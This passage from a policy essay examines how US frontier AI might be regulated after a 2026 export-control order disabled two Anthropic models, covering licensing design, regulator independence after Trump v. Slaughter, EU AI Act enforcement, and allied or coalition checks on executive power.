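On 12 June 2026, days after Amodei's first proposal, the government blocked two frontier models without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It said the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

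Some critics blamed Amodei, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* quotes as writing, "One reaps what one sows." But Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and safeguards against arbitrary decisions, whereas the order Anthropic received shortly after 5 p.m. on a Friday came without an explanation.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration's voluntary testing system had in practice become a compulsory licence. OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball says nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He accepts that the security concerns were serious.

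The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* claims that no American authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI before it becomes too dangerous. There may be no power designed for that purpose, but the June order shows that officials can get a similar result with a law written for something else. This strengthens the case for a defined process with published criteria, written reasons and a deadline, so that a developer would at least know what to challenge in court.

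A licensing law would still add to the president's power unless it also restricted the tools the president already has. Congress could declare licensing the only legal way to block a model. It made a similar declaration about surveillance in 1978, but President Bush bypassed it in 2001.

Officials could abuse a licensing system by blocking an opponent's model or approving a friend's. Congress could limit improper blocks by requiring a judge's approval for any that last more than a few days. Improper approvals are harder to prevent because courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law against someone, but Congress could let states sue when a regulator ignores a dangerous model.

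Ordinary lawsuits also help, because a president cannot simply order a private plaintiff to drop a case. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulation. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), contractors can escape some claims over equipment built to the government's specifications. If courts extended that defence to AI, liability would be weakest for the developers that work most closely with the state.

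Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders prefer a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would give officials fewer favours to distribute than a licence would, though officials would still have to decide which models it covered.

### How independent a regulator can be

Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds for blocking a model. Congress might once have given that job to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good reason. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

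On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must control the commission because it "unquestionably exercises executive power", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The majority also made the democratic argument that although voters do not elect commissioners, the power to remove them keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted by Texas Standard. A regulator that nobody could remove might also come to favour the companies it regulated.

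On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not let Fed governor Lisa Cook argue her case before Trump fired her. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the exception rests on a tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, so the president could probably fire its leaders at will.

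Staff below them may keep more protection. Walker (2026), in *The Unitary Executive at the Border (and Beyond)*, doubts that *Slaughter* will reach most civil servants, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that it could have "major implications" for them. Even protected staff can be ordered to stop work. Ball writes that senior officials fired a new head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre within days, and that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

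Congress could make it matter less who leads the regulator by requiring its testers to send their results to Congress and the states at the same time as the White House. Firing the director afterwards would not undo that disclosure.

### Checks from allied democracies

An American president cannot dismiss a European judge or regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models, including American ones. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

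European regulators could use these powers to uncover dangers that an American regulator had ignored. They would learn much less about how the Pentagon used the same model, because of the exemption for national security. The president can also put pressure on Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

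European court rulings have already led the United States to change its surveillance policy. The EU's highest court struck down a transatlantic data-transfer agreement in 2015 and its replacement in July 2020. In the 2020 ruling, it found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection and no adequate way to seek redress. President Biden responded in 2022 with an order that limited surveillance and created a special court to hear complaints from foreigners. Europe had bargaining power because of its trade with the United States, which Americans under surveillance did not have.

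But the special court sits inside the executive branch, and a president could revoke the order that created it. The EU also relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board when it approved the new arrangement, and that board lost its quorum in January 2025. A lower EU court upheld the arrangement that September, but it judged the arrangement as it stood when the EU approved it in 2023. If a president abandoned these protections, European judges could again restrict the flow of data, though not the surveillance itself.

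Britain's AI Security Institute relies on cooperation. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it has no power to block an American model. The June order on foreign nationals would presumably have covered British testers too, so an American president may be able to end this check by letter.

### A coalition project

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, which is an argument for sharing control of any joint project to build advanced AI. If a majority of five countries controlled the project, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least three would turn would be about 0.9 per cent.

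The real advantage would be smaller, because democracies influence one another and can decline together. There would also be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five turned authoritarian (1 − 0.9⁵). That country's government might already have a copy of the model. If all the data centres were in one country, its leader could ignore the members' votes. Members could reduce that danger by spreading the data centres among their countries, though this would give spies more places to attack.

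Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a somewhat encouraging precedent for sharing control of a technology. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the consortium, and in 1971 it accepted a cap of 40 per cent on any member's vote. But Intelsat ran a telephone and television network, and the United States might be much less willing to share control of a technology it considered decisive in war.

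Allies can also help one another get around their own rules. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications for decades. In 2013 a Canadian judge found that his country's intelligence service had withheld from his court its plans to ask foreign partners to monitor Canadians abroad. Two years later, a British tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving American intercepts had been unlawful because the government had kept the rules secret. The arrangements became lawful once the government disclosed more of the rules. A parliamentary committee had earlier found no evidence that British spies used PRISM, an American surveillance programme, to evade the law.

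AI could make intelligence exchanges between allies more useful. Most surveillance laws protect a country's own residents better than foreigners. Each ally could use a model to search the messages of its partners' citizens and send back a summary, so that no government searched its own people's messages. A coalition treaty could forbid members from requesting anything they could not lawfully collect themselves. To check compliance, someone outside the intelligence services would need access to the requests, including secret ones.
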